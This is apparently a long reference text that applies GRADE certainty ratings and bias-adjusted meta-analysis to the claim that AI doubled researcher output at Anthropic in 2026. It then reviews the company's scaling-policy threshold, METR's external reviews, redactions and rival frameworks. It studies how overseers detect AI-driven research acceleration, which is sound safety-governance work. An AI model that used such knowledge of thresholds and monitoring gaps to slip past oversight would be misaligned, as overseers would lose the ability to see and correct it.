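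Raters can also raise the certainty rating of evidence from non-randomised studies. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows them to add one level for a relative risk above 2 and two levels for one above 5, because hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce effects that large. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the rating by one level. Raters can also raise the rating when more of the treatment produces more of the effect (a dose-response gradient).

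*Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* lists a third reason to raise the certainty rating, which is in the full version of GRADE but not in Core GRADE. If every plausible bias would have hidden an effect and the effect still appears, it is probably real and may be larger than it looks. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* adds the reverse case, where studies find no effect even though every plausible bias would have exaggerated one.

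Raters who use ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions) start non-randomised studies at high certainty instead of low, then lower the rating for the problems they find. They use the tool to assess hidden differences between groups directly, along with six other sources of bias. If they started at low and also lowered the rating for hidden differences, they would count those differences twice. According to Guyatt and colleagues, starting at high with ROBINS-I should lead to the same rating as starting at low without it.

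Evidence from randomised trials can fall from high to very low, as it did in a comparison of two ways to widen a narrowed mitral valve. Six trials with 458 patients compared open surgery with a catheter procedure. The review asked which better prevents symptoms of heart failure in the long term, but none of the trials measured long-term symptoms. They measured the area of the valve after 30 months, which lowered the rating one level for indirectness. The rating fell another level for imprecision, because the difference in area was 0.13 square centimetres with a confidence interval that included zero, and a third for inconsistency, because the trials disagreed with each other.

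### Rating a claim about AI research

The ratings below are this reference's own. They concern the claim that in mid-2026 AI at least doubled researcher output at a leading developer. The population is the developer's research staff, and the intervention is the AI they had at the time. The comparison is the same staff with the same computing power but no AI. The outcome is researcher uplift, which must be at least 2 for the claim to hold. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

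GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome together. *A methodologic survey on use of the GRADE approach in evidence syntheses* lists rating each study separately as a misuse. The exercise here departs from normal practice by rating five kinds of evidence one at a time to show where each loses certainty.

**Trials.** METR's early 2025 trial starts at high certainty. It found that AI slowed developers down, which is evidence against the claim, so its rating is the certainty that uplift was below 2. The developers knew which tasks allowed AI, but the trial isn't rated down for risk of bias because screen recordings gave almost the same result as their reported times. Inconsistency doesn't apply to a single trial. The confidence interval corresponds to working at 0.72 to 0.98 times the normal speed, far below the threshold, and there is no sign that METR withheld unfavourable results. Developers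 sometimes chose not to use AI when they could, but this doesn't lower the rating either, because the claim is about AI as researchers actually use it.

Indirectness is a much bigger problem. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a close parallel. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19. New variants then replaced the virus those patients had caught, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies bound poorly to the new variants. Although the trials had been sound, a World Health Organization panel decided that they had become "very indirect" evidence and recommended strongly against the treatments.

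METR's trial loses two levels for indirectness because its models were more than a year older than those in question, and METR's later experiments suggest that newer models help more. It loses a third because it timed open-source developers on tasks they had listed in advance, whereas the claim concerns everything a company's researchers produce. This brings the trial to very low certainty. Core GRADE normally stops at two levels for indirectness, which would leave it at low.

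METR's second trial ends at very low too. It loses one level for the missing developers and tasks and two for indirectness.

**Surveys.** Anthropic's March 2026 poll, with its median of 4, covers the right people and a model close to those of mid-2026. It starts at low certainty because nobody assigned staff to work without AI. Under Core GRADE, studies that compare treated patients with historical controls almost always rate very low, and the comparison here is weaker still because staff had to imagine working without AI. The poll therefore drops to very low for risk of bias. People tend to overrate AI's help, which favours the claim, so the direction of the bias is no reason to avoid the downgrade.

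The doubt about whether staff meant speed or output would lower the rating another level, but it is already very low, the bottom of the scale. METR's wider survey is also rated very low, and is marked down further because it covers other workplaces. Its medians for value, between 1.4 and 2, don't exceed the threshold.

**Company records.** Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code also starts at low certainty. It loses a level for risk of bias because much else changed at the company between the two periods compared. Merged code is also a surrogate, an outcome measured in place of the one that matters. Guyatt and colleagues would take two levels off a study that used calcium and phosphate metabolism to predict fractures, but perhaps only one if it used bone density, which predicts them better. Merged code is more like the calcium measurement, because a large increase can come from wordy or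 unimportant code.

Kwa's model is meant to close this gap by estimating researcher uplift from code. Core GRADE leaves out such modelling because its designers expect it to add little rigour. Kwa's model does at least show how much the estimate depends on the assumptions, since different assumptions give an uplift of anywhere from about 1.6 to 4.

Publication bias is a further concern, since companies choose which of their figures to release. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues give the example of the antidepressant reboxetine. Reviewers who obtained the manufacturer's unpublished data found that the published trials had overstated the drug's benefit over placebo by up to 115%. No one has shown that Anthropic withholds unfavourable figures, but outsiders have no register of planned measurements to check its published figures against.

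This evidence doesn't qualify to be raised by two levels, even though eight is well above the threshold of five, because the rule excludes studies that have already lost a level for bias. The rule's thresholds also come from models of hidden differences between patients, which don't measure how far wordy code can inflate a count.

A dose-response gradient can also mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The rise in code at Anthropic as models improved looks like a dose-response gradient, but working habits and company priorities may have changed over the same period.

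**Overall pace.** This evidence starts at low because it compares two periods at one company. METR estimates a pace multiplier of 1.9 for Anthropic, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. Under Greenblatt's rule, that implies an uplift of about 3.8, or 2.8 if labour has an exponent of 0.7. The lower end of METR's interval, a pace of 1.5, still implies about 2.4 with the original exponent, so the evidence loses no level for imprecision. The mismatch between pace and output also seems too small to lower the rating. The evidence drops to very low because a late-arriving training method could explain part of the change and METR's other analyses gave ratios as low as 1.1. METR did check training compute, the main rival explanation, so the decision is close and a more generous rater might leave the evidence at low.

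Most benchmarks have no group of people working with AI, so GRADE has no natural starting level for them. The nearest equivalent is a study in which every patient receives the treatment. Evidence from such a study starts at low certainty and almost always falls to very low. Benchmarks also measure capability, which is a distant surrogate for output.

| Source | Start | Levels lost | Rating | Points to an uplift of 2 or more? |
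|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | High | Indirectness, three | Very low | No |
| Anthropic's staff poll | Low | Risk of bias; indirectness | Very low | Yes |
| Anthropic's code count | Low | Risk of bias; indirectness; publication bias | Very low | Probably |
| Anthropic's capability index | Low | Risk of bias | Very low | Yes |
| Benchmarks | Low | Risk of bias; indirectness | Very low | No direct estimate |

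In GRADE's standard wording, we are very uncertain whether AI at least doubled researcher output at a leading developer in mid-2026.

The trial started two levels above every other source, but it lost more for indirectness than any of them, which removed its advantage. A reader who followed the rule that trials beat surveys would have given it the most weight, and might have concluded that AI was slowing down Anthropic's researchers. The trial was a good measurement, but of other people using models that Anthropic had since replaced several times, whereas the poll measured the right thing poorly.

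### Objections to GRADE

Two raters can rate the same evidence differently. Review teams set different thresholds for deciding that a study has a high risk of bias. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe one team that required a single serious flaw, another that required two out of seven and a third that required three out of eight. They also report low agreement between raters who use RoB 2, a common tool for judging trials, and frequent mistakes by teams using ROBINS-I.

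The AI ratings have the same weakness. A rater who marked METR's first trial down two levels for indirectness, and no further, would leave it at low, above the poll, and the table would then favour the evidence against a doubling. Defenders of GRADE reply that everyone can see which step caused the difference. SUPPORT Summaries, for example, argues that a systematic approach opens each judgement to scrutiny and debate. That is an advantage over an unexplained verdict, but it doesn't make the raters agree. A company that wanted to avoid an alarm could also defend each of its rating choices separately.

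GRADE also suits questions that researchers can study repeatedly, such as whether a drug works. Nobody can rerun 2026 at Anthropic with half the staff working without AI. Evidence about a single trend therefore starts at low and easily falls to very low, the bottom rating, where GRADE can't separate better evidence from worse. The capability index would be rated very low even as evidence for the weaker claim that AI raised output at all, because the deduction for bias would remain.

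Environmental health researchers face a similar problem because they can't randomly assign people to breathe polluted air. At the National Academies workshop, Hanna Boogaard described a review of 350 observational studies of traffic pollution that started the evidence at moderate. The studies met three of four important design criteria, and only an experiment could have met the fourth. Starting the AI evidence at moderate would raise the capability index to low, while the poll and the code count, with at least two deductions each, would stay at very low. That ranking seems fairer. However, the pollution review could compare results from many populations, whereas the AI evidence comes mostly from one company.

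Another complaint is that GRADE penalises disagreement between studies even when it has real causes. METR's two trials and the one by Nadgir and colleagues gave different results, but if AI is improving, results from different dates should differ. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this complaint by defining inconsistency as unexplained variation. When a credible cause explains the differences, raters divide the evidence into groups and rate each separately.

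Under GRADE's strict standard for explaining variation in results, researchers should name a few likely causes before seeing the results and predict the direction of each effect. Comparisons within a study count for more than comparisons between studies. Better tools are a plausible cause here, and the ten developers who took part in both METR trials provide something closer to a within-study comparison. But the three experiments also differ in tasks and participants, so tools may explain only part of the variation.

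Boogaard also pointed out that GRADE lowers certainty when studies disagree but doesn't raise it when they agree. Her review did not lower its rating despite large differences in the size of the effect, because almost every study found harm. For AI research, agreement between the poll, the code count and the capability index would not raise certainty. That is reasonable for the poll and the code count, which may share a bias. It is harder to justify for sources whose errors are unrelated, because triangulation would count their agreement in favour of the claim.

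Finally, GRADE fixes the wording for each level because readers may take "low certainty" to mean that a treatment does nothing. If the evidence suggests an important benefit, raters write that the treatment "has" the benefit at high certainty, "likely has" it at moderate certainty and "may have" it at low certainty. At very low certainty, they say only that they are very uncertain. They use the same scale of "likely" and "may" when they believe a treatment does little. A company that reported "no evidence of acceleration" on the basis of a very low rating would therefore be misusing the system. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues criticise guideline panels for a similar mistake, declaring that no evidence exists when they have only indirect evidence.

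### Separating certainty from action

A certainty rating is only one of the factors a panel considers when making a recommendation. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) describes how panels combine it with the balance of good and bad consequences, the value people place on each, and the resources required. A panel can be highly certain that a cancer drug prolongs life and still recommend it only weakly, because patients differ in how much they mind its side effects.

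Weak evidence can support action too, usually through a conditional recommendation, which allows for different choices in different circumstances. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) makes conditional recommendations the rule for low-certainty evidence "under all but special circumstances". GRADE recognises five situations that can justify a strong recommendation despite low certainty. One is a life-threatening emergency, such as a severe bleed in a patient on warfarin, which doctors treat with vitamin K although the evidence for it is weak. Another is a possible catastrophic harm, which can justify a strong recommendation against a treatment even when the evidence of harm is uncertain.

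MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes the five as situations in which a panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. An AI developer can use the same test to help choose precautions. Suppose a company responds to the current evidence by giving outside evaluators more access to its records, and uplift later turns out to have been only 1.3. The company would have little to regret, since the records would also have helped to settle the question. It could regret stopping development for a year much more, so the case for stopping would depend more on how much harm waiting might do.

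## Combining the sources in one estimate

Neither triangulation nor GRADE gives the probability that researcher uplift at Anthropic has passed a particular level. The range from triangulation, about 1.1 to 4, includes both a modest gain and one large enough to double the pace of algorithmic progress, without showing which is more likely. A GRADE rating of very low is compatible with either a 5% or a 60% chance that AI has doubled researchers' output. Forecasters need to tell these apart, because a burdensome precaution may be sensible at 60% but wasteful at 5%.

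Medical statisticians can produce such a probability with bias-adjusted synthesis. They estimate how far bias has moved each study's result, correct for it, widen the interval to reflect their doubts about the correction, and then average the corrected results.

### Putting numbers on bias

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, developed a version simple enough for routine use. For each study they assume that

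reading = truth + bias + chance error

In an ordinary meta-analysis, a study's weight depends only on its chance error, so a large but badly flawed study can dominate the average. To correct for this, researchers give each study's bias an expected size and a standard deviation, which measures how far the true bias might be from that size. They subtract the expected bias from the study's result and widen the interval around it to reflect their uncertainty about the bias. The more uncertain they are, the less weight the study gets.

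Turner and colleagues distinguish internal bias, which comes from flaws in how a study answered its own question, from external bias, which arises because the study asked a somewhat different question from the target question. To separate them, the assessors write a short plan for an ideal version of each study. Differences between the real study and the ideal one are internal biases, and differences between the ideal study and the target question are external biases. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) reports that randomised trials generally have little internal bias but a lot of external bias. METR's first trial fits this pattern, since it was done carefully but studied different people and tools from those that matter for a question about Anthropic in 2026.

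Assessors use judgement to estimate the size of each bias. For most biases, an assessor imagines that the treatment does nothing and estimates the effect the study would still show. The assessor gives a range that is twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. Turner and colleagues chose this 67% range because people judge moderately likely ranges better than nearly certain ones. The range extends about one standard deviation on either side of the expected bias.

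They tested the method on eight studies of anti-D, an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus negative blood from producing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was a randomised trial, and many compared treated women with women from earlier years. Four assessors, the paper's own authors, judged every bias. Adjusting for these biases changed the combined odds ratio only from 0.28 to 0.25, but almost tripled its variance. The interval widened from 0.17–0.46 to 0.11–0.56, which still clearly showed that the injection worked. Using each assessor's judgements alone gave odds ratios from 0.25 to 0.31, so the choice of assessor made little difference in this case.

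In other cases the adjustment changes the conclusion. *A quantitative approach to evidence triangulation* (2024) applied a similar method to beta-carotene and coronary heart disease. Five trials and a genetic study had found almost no effect, while 13 observational studies suggested that a high intake reduced the risk by 17%. After adjustment the three kinds of study agreed, with a combined relative risk of 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02). Such agreement is convincing only if the assessors didn't choose their estimates of the biases to produce it. Turner and colleagues therefore say that assessors should not let a study's result influence these estimates, and ideally should not know the result.

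### A worked example

The following example estimates researcher uplift at Anthropic in mid-2026 from four readings. All the biases and standard deviations are illustrative, since no panel has assessed them.

The trial reading, 1.22, is the speedup for returning developers in METR's second trial. The survey reading, 2.0, is the highest of METR's three medians for value. The code reading, 2.83, is Kwa's simplest conversion of Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output. The pace reading, 2.54, starts from METR's pace multiplier of 1.9. Attributing 80% of the increase to AI on a logarithmic scale gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, which Greenblatt's rule converts to an uplift of 1.67^(1/0.55), or 2.54.

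The calculation uses natural logarithms because uplift multiplies output. On this scale, overstating uplift by a factor of 1.28 is a bias of +0.25, and understating it by the same factor is a bias of −0.25.

| Source | Reading | Log of reading | Assumed bias | Adjusted log | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 1.22 | 0.20 | −0.35 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Survey | 2.00 | 0.69 | +0.25 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 37% |
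| Code output | 2.83 | 1.04 | +0.20 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 27% |
| Pace | 2.54 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 13% |

Each source's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. For the trial this is 1/0.38², or 6.9. The total for the four sources is 30.2, so the trial gets 23% of the weight. The weighted average of the adjusted logs is 0.64, and its standard deviation is 1/√30.2, or 0.18. Converting back from logs gives an estimated uplift of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.7. The chance that uplift exceeds 2 is 38%, and the chance that it exceeds 3.5, the level at which algorithmic progress doubles under Greenblatt's rule, is about 0.04%.

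The trial's confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 for chance error, so most of the 0.38 used here reflects possible bias from missing developers, withheld tasks and older tools. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) criticised posts that presented the trial as proof of an 18% productivity gain, since METR considered the data unreliable. The example therefore includes the trial but gives it a wide standard deviation.

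The code count has almost no chance error, because it covers every active contributor. A conventional meta-analysis would therefore give it far more weight than the trial or the pace estimate, even though verbose and low-value code could make it badly wrong.

The example treats every bias as a fixed amount added to the log of the uplift. That is doubtful for the bias from the trial's older tools, because a tool that did nothing would show no effect in any version. Turner and colleagues call a bias proportional if it grows with the effect. If the trial captured half of the effect on the log scale, its adjusted estimate would be 1.22², or 1.49, instead of 1.73. This would lower the combined estimate from 1.90 to 1.83.

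The adjusted readings range from 1.56 to 2.54, while the original ones ranged from 1.22 to 2.83. The adjusted readings differ by no more than we would expect from their standard deviations. In a medical review, this agreement would suggest that the assessors had accounted for the main biases. Here it is weak evidence, because there are only four readings, their standard deviations are large, and all the readings were public before anyone chose the bias adjustments.

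### When sources share a bias

The calculation assumes that the four errors are unrelated. If they are, an underestimate elsewhere may offset an overestimate in the survey, and the average is more precise than any single source. But the survey, the code count and the pace estimate all lack random assignment, so the AI effect in each could include gains that had another cause, such as more experienced staff or better organisation. This error would push all three in the same direction.

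Suppose the three sources also share an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25. Combining the sources reduces the standard deviation of their separate errors to 0.21 but does not reduce the shared error, so the combined estimate's total error has a standard deviation of 0.32. Adding a hundred more sources with the same shared error would not bring this below 0.25.

| Assumption | Estimate | 95% interval | Chance above 2 | Chance above 3.5 |
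|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra error | 1.90 | 1.3 to 2.7 | 38% | 0.04% |
| Extra error, separate for each of the three | 1.91 | 1.3 to 2.9 | 41% | 0.2% |
| Extra error, shared by the three | 1.85 | 1.1 to 3.0 | 38% | 0.5% |

The shared error hardly changes the estimate or the chance that uplift exceeds 2, but it makes an uplift above 3.5 about 13 times as likely. The middle row shows that part of this increase comes from making each source less certain, and the rest from the sources being wrong together. The trial's weight rises from 23% to 42% because it is the only source without the shared error.

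An analyst who ignored shared bias could therefore get the central estimate about right and still badly underestimate the chance of an extreme result, which matters most for an early warning. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own analysis. They expected biases to be positively correlated across studies but did not include the correlation, so they thought the studies deserved even less weight than the analysis gave them.

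The shape of the distribution matters more than the shared bias. The chances above come from a normal curve, on which results far from the centre are extremely rare. A t-distribution with four degrees of freedom has a similar centre but heavier tails, which allow for an assessor having missed a bias. On the t-distribution, the chance that uplift exceeds 3.5 is 1.4% without the extra error and 3.1% with the shared one. An uplift of 5.3 would double overall progress by Greenblatt's estimate. With the shared error, the chance of exceeding it is 0.001% on the normal curve and 0.7% on the t-distribution. The four readings aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

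### Changing one assumption

The next table returns to the version without extra error and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Estimate | Chance above 2 | Chance above 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 38% | 0.04% |
| Survey reading of 1.4, not 2.0 | 1.66 | 16% | 0.002% |
| Survey bias of 0, not +0.25 | 2.08 | 58% | 0.2% |
| Code bias of +0.58, not +0.20 | 1.71 | 19% | 0.004% |
| Pace reading of 1.9, not 2.54 | 1.82 | 31% | 0.02% |
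| Pace reading of 3.8, not 2.54 | 2.00 | 50% | 0.1% |

The survey affects the estimate most because it has the most weight. METR's highest and lowest medians differ only in how the question was worded, but using the lowest instead of the highest cuts the chance of an uplift above 2 from 38% to 16%. However, respondents may have overrated AI, and Anthropic's staff may have gained more from it than the respondents did. If these two errors cancel, the survey's bias is zero and an uplift above 2 becomes more likely than not. The larger code bias corresponds to Rush's view that the real increase in useful code was closer to 2.5 times than eight.

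The pace reading of 1.9 comes from an argument in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli reasons that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50% rather than 80%.

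This could happen under Greenblatt's rule. If researcher uplift and compute for experiments, measured against its earlier trend, both rise by the same factor, the pace rises by that factor too. An uplift of 1.9 is then enough to explain a pace of 1.9. Without the extra compute, the same uplift would have raised the pace to only 1.42, a little under half of the increase. Anthropic could test this explanation by publishing how much compute its researchers used for experiments.

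The reading of 3.8 corrects a simplification in the other direction. The example treats METR's pace multiplier as if it covered only algorithmic progress, but Greenblatt attributes a third of overall progress to larger training runs.

Even this correction has a modest effect, because the pace estimate gets only 13% of the weight. That may be too little for the most direct evidence about Anthropic. Cotra, who concludes from METR's assessment that AI progress has already accelerated dramatically, would presumably give it much more. If the pace reading is 3.8 and its standard deviation is halved, the combined estimate rises to 2.4 and the chance of an uplift above 2 rises to 88%. Cotra and a more sceptical reader would then disagree mostly about how much to trust METR's attribution of the faster pace to AI, which depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

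### Where a prior could come from

A forecaster would normally start with a prior, a probability distribution for uplift that doesn't use the four readings. In this calculation, a prior acts like a fifth source with its own centre and standard deviation. The example has no prior, which amounts to assuming that every value on the log scale was equally likely before the evidence came in. Few people would accept that, since it makes an uplift of 50 as plausible as an uplift of 1.5.

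Surveys of forecasters are one possible source. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) reports a pilot, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. This meant that effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with savings from better algorithms, would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

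These figures are hard to use as a prior for uplift in mid-2026. They concern a later period and include progress from larger hardware investments. Each is a single probability for an extreme outcome, not a full distribution. The sample was also tiny, and participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

The pilot is more useful for showing which evidence forecasters thought would change their minds. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median forecast would rise to 18% and the experts' would be almost unchanged at 20.5%, removing most of the disagreement between the groups. They would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

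A forecast's range can also be far too narrow. If AI alone had caused the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt expected for the year, his rule would imply an uplift of 1.3 to 1.6. Treating that range as one standard deviation on either side of the centre gives a prior with more than twice the weight of the four readings together. This lowers the combined estimate from 1.9 to 1.55 and the chance of an uplift above 2 from 38% to 0.4%. A prior with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.4 gives an estimate of 1.8 and a 27% chance of an uplift above 2. METR later found a much faster pace than Greenblatt had expected, so the wider prior would have been better.

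Newer forecasts are mostly higher, but they tend to use the same evidence as the readings. Kwa's July 2026 essay, which analysed the code count, also suggested that uplift could reach about 3.5 within the next year or so. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's records of its own research. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year starts from METR's assessment. The forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 in METR's survey comes from the same people who supplied the survey reading.

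Using any of these as a prior alongside the four readings would count some evidence twice and make the result look too certain. A prior should come from forecasts made before the readings existed, or from forecasters who haven't seen them. If neither is available, it is better to use a wide prior and report how much that prior changes the answer.

### The objection about false precision

One objection to this method is that nobody measured the biases. The +0.20 bias for the code count is a guess, and multiplying and averaging guesses produces figures such as 0.04% that look like measurements. The arithmetic could also make a company's convenient choices look technical.

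Defenders of bias adjustment reply that the alternatives also rely on guesses. Averaging the raw readings in effect assumes that every bias is exactly zero, which is usually a worse guess than the adjuster's. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, which reanalysed two studies of pesticides and cancer, argues that describing a study's weaknesses in words still tends to leave readers overconfident about the reported result. Turner and colleagues add that reviewers who discard weak studies and treat the rest as perfect are making even stronger judgements, and making them less openly.

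The reply is convincing about whether to adjust for bias, but not about how precisely to report the result. The changes tested above move the central estimate between about 1.7 and 2.4, so "roughly 2" fairly describes what these assumptions imply. The chance of an uplift above 3.5 ranges from 0.002% to 3%, a factor of more than a thousand, and no single figure in that range deserves much trust. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* notes that researchers still have little guidance on finding all the biases an analysis should include. Leaving out a bias amounts to assuming it is zero, so even a careful analysis is probably somewhat too confident.

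A panel's estimates would be better than one analyst's guesses. For *Objectively Measured Physical Activity and Fat Mass in Children*, six people with quantitative training judged the internal biases and five with subject knowledge judged the external ones. Each group discussed a study without mentioning numbers, then its members marked their ranges independently so that one confident person could not set the figure for everyone.

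Turner and colleagues recommend four or five assessors. For each study, every assessor needed about an hour, plus at least an hour of preparation, and one person spent at least three hours on the study's checklist. At that rate, five assessors could judge the four AI sources in a little over 50 hours of work in total. Turner and colleagues also suggest that interested parties approve the assessors in advance and that the panel publish its judgements, to make it harder for a company to choose bias estimates that suit it. Anyone who disagreed could then change a number and see whether it affected the answer.

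## Deciding when to raise the alarm

Someone has to decide in advance what level of acceleration calls for action, how sure they need to be, and who has to supply the evidence. Without those decisions, a company or government won't know what to do about a 38% chance that AI has doubled researchers' output. Anthropic had a written threshold throughout 2026, and the company's statements and METR's reviews show how that threshold worked in practice.

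### One threshold through 2026

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks as its models improve. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, two conditions must hold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The faster pace must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. The company can therefore raise the alarm before the doubling happens and without proving its cause.

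In its February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, Anthropic defended a different claim, that AI could not yet fully automate research. It judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. Most of its autonomy tests were already saturated, so it relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

METR found that the February report did not adequately support this conclusion. Five of the 16 respondents had initially chosen something higher than the lowest answer, which was that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic questioned those five in direct messages and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic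 had strongly pressured anyone, but noted that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey.

METR also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough. Progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating any risky field of science. Evidence from public use isn't available for a model that only its developer uses.

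METR completed the review on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that neither the February report nor the review covered. Anthropic thought this model was also far from the threshold, because it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take ten times the uplift its staff reported. Greenblatt estimated that the reported uplift was already nearly enough. Whether the staff poll was reassuring or alarming therefore depended on how the reader converted uplift into pace. On 2 April, Anthropic had also clarified the threshold's language about AI doubling the rate of progress, after readers found it unclear, and said this did not significantly change the policy.

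In June, METR (2026) tested the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on a separate, open-ended research task it made poor choices about how to measure success. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. However, these tests alone couldn't set an upper limit on what the model could do.

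In its second risk report, published in August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with a private one that METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

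The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic thought the factor was more likely to be below 2 than above it. But readers couldn't tell how close the company's estimate was to the threshold, which an early warning is supposed to reveal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complained more generally that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

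Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn. In late September, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its system card for Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. In the first week of November, it said in an amended prospectus for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

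Two more documents followed within a week. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In its prospectus on 10 November, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go. Still, people who read only one of the documents would have come away with opposite impressions, depending on which one they read.

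### Who has to prove what

METR's main estimate of the pace at Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes the threshold of 2, the estimate can't show whether the pace is above or below it. The alarm would therefore go off if Anthropic had to prove that it was below the threshold, but not if its critics had to prove that it was above.

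If the interval kept the same proportions, critics could prove a doubling only once the estimate reached about 2.5, and Anthropic could rule one out only if the estimate fell below about 1.4. Between those values, neither side could settle the question. As Brinsa explains, METR's interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for which models are included. The undecided range is therefore wider in practice.

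The choice of baseline adds another uncertainty. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR compared it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. AI may already have helped a little in that period, which would make 1.9 too low for the policy's purposes. But Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, and if it was faster in some earlier period, 1.9 would be too high.

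Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February. There are good reasons to revise an unclear threshold, and METR had asked Anthropic to consider acceleration short of full automation. But a company that writes its own threshold and judges whether it has met it can delay an alarm without misstating any numbers. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. It declared in November that it had met the threshold, before it had seen this in current models, which was earlier than a strict reading of the data required.

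Anthropic also controlled how much of the evidence its critics could see. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason also concerns safety if faster progress is dangerous. METR did not endorse the reasoning, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". If critics must prove that a company has crossed a threshold, these redactions remove much of the evidence they would need.

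METR's position became stronger during the year. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the February review. In the autumn, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and the company can sustain that pace for several months.

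Making the same progress in a fifth of the time means a pace multiplier of 5, far above Anthropic's threshold of 2. The High level could be reached well before the pace of progress doubles. Even if having an assistant helped as much as doubling a researcher's speed, Greenblatt's rule implies that algorithms would improve only 1.46 times as fast.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. The first applies when AI has substantially accelerated progress relative to the historical rate. The second applies when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The framework doesn't give a number for "substantially", so two assessors could agree that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and still disagree about whether the company had reached the first level.

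### What each mistake costs

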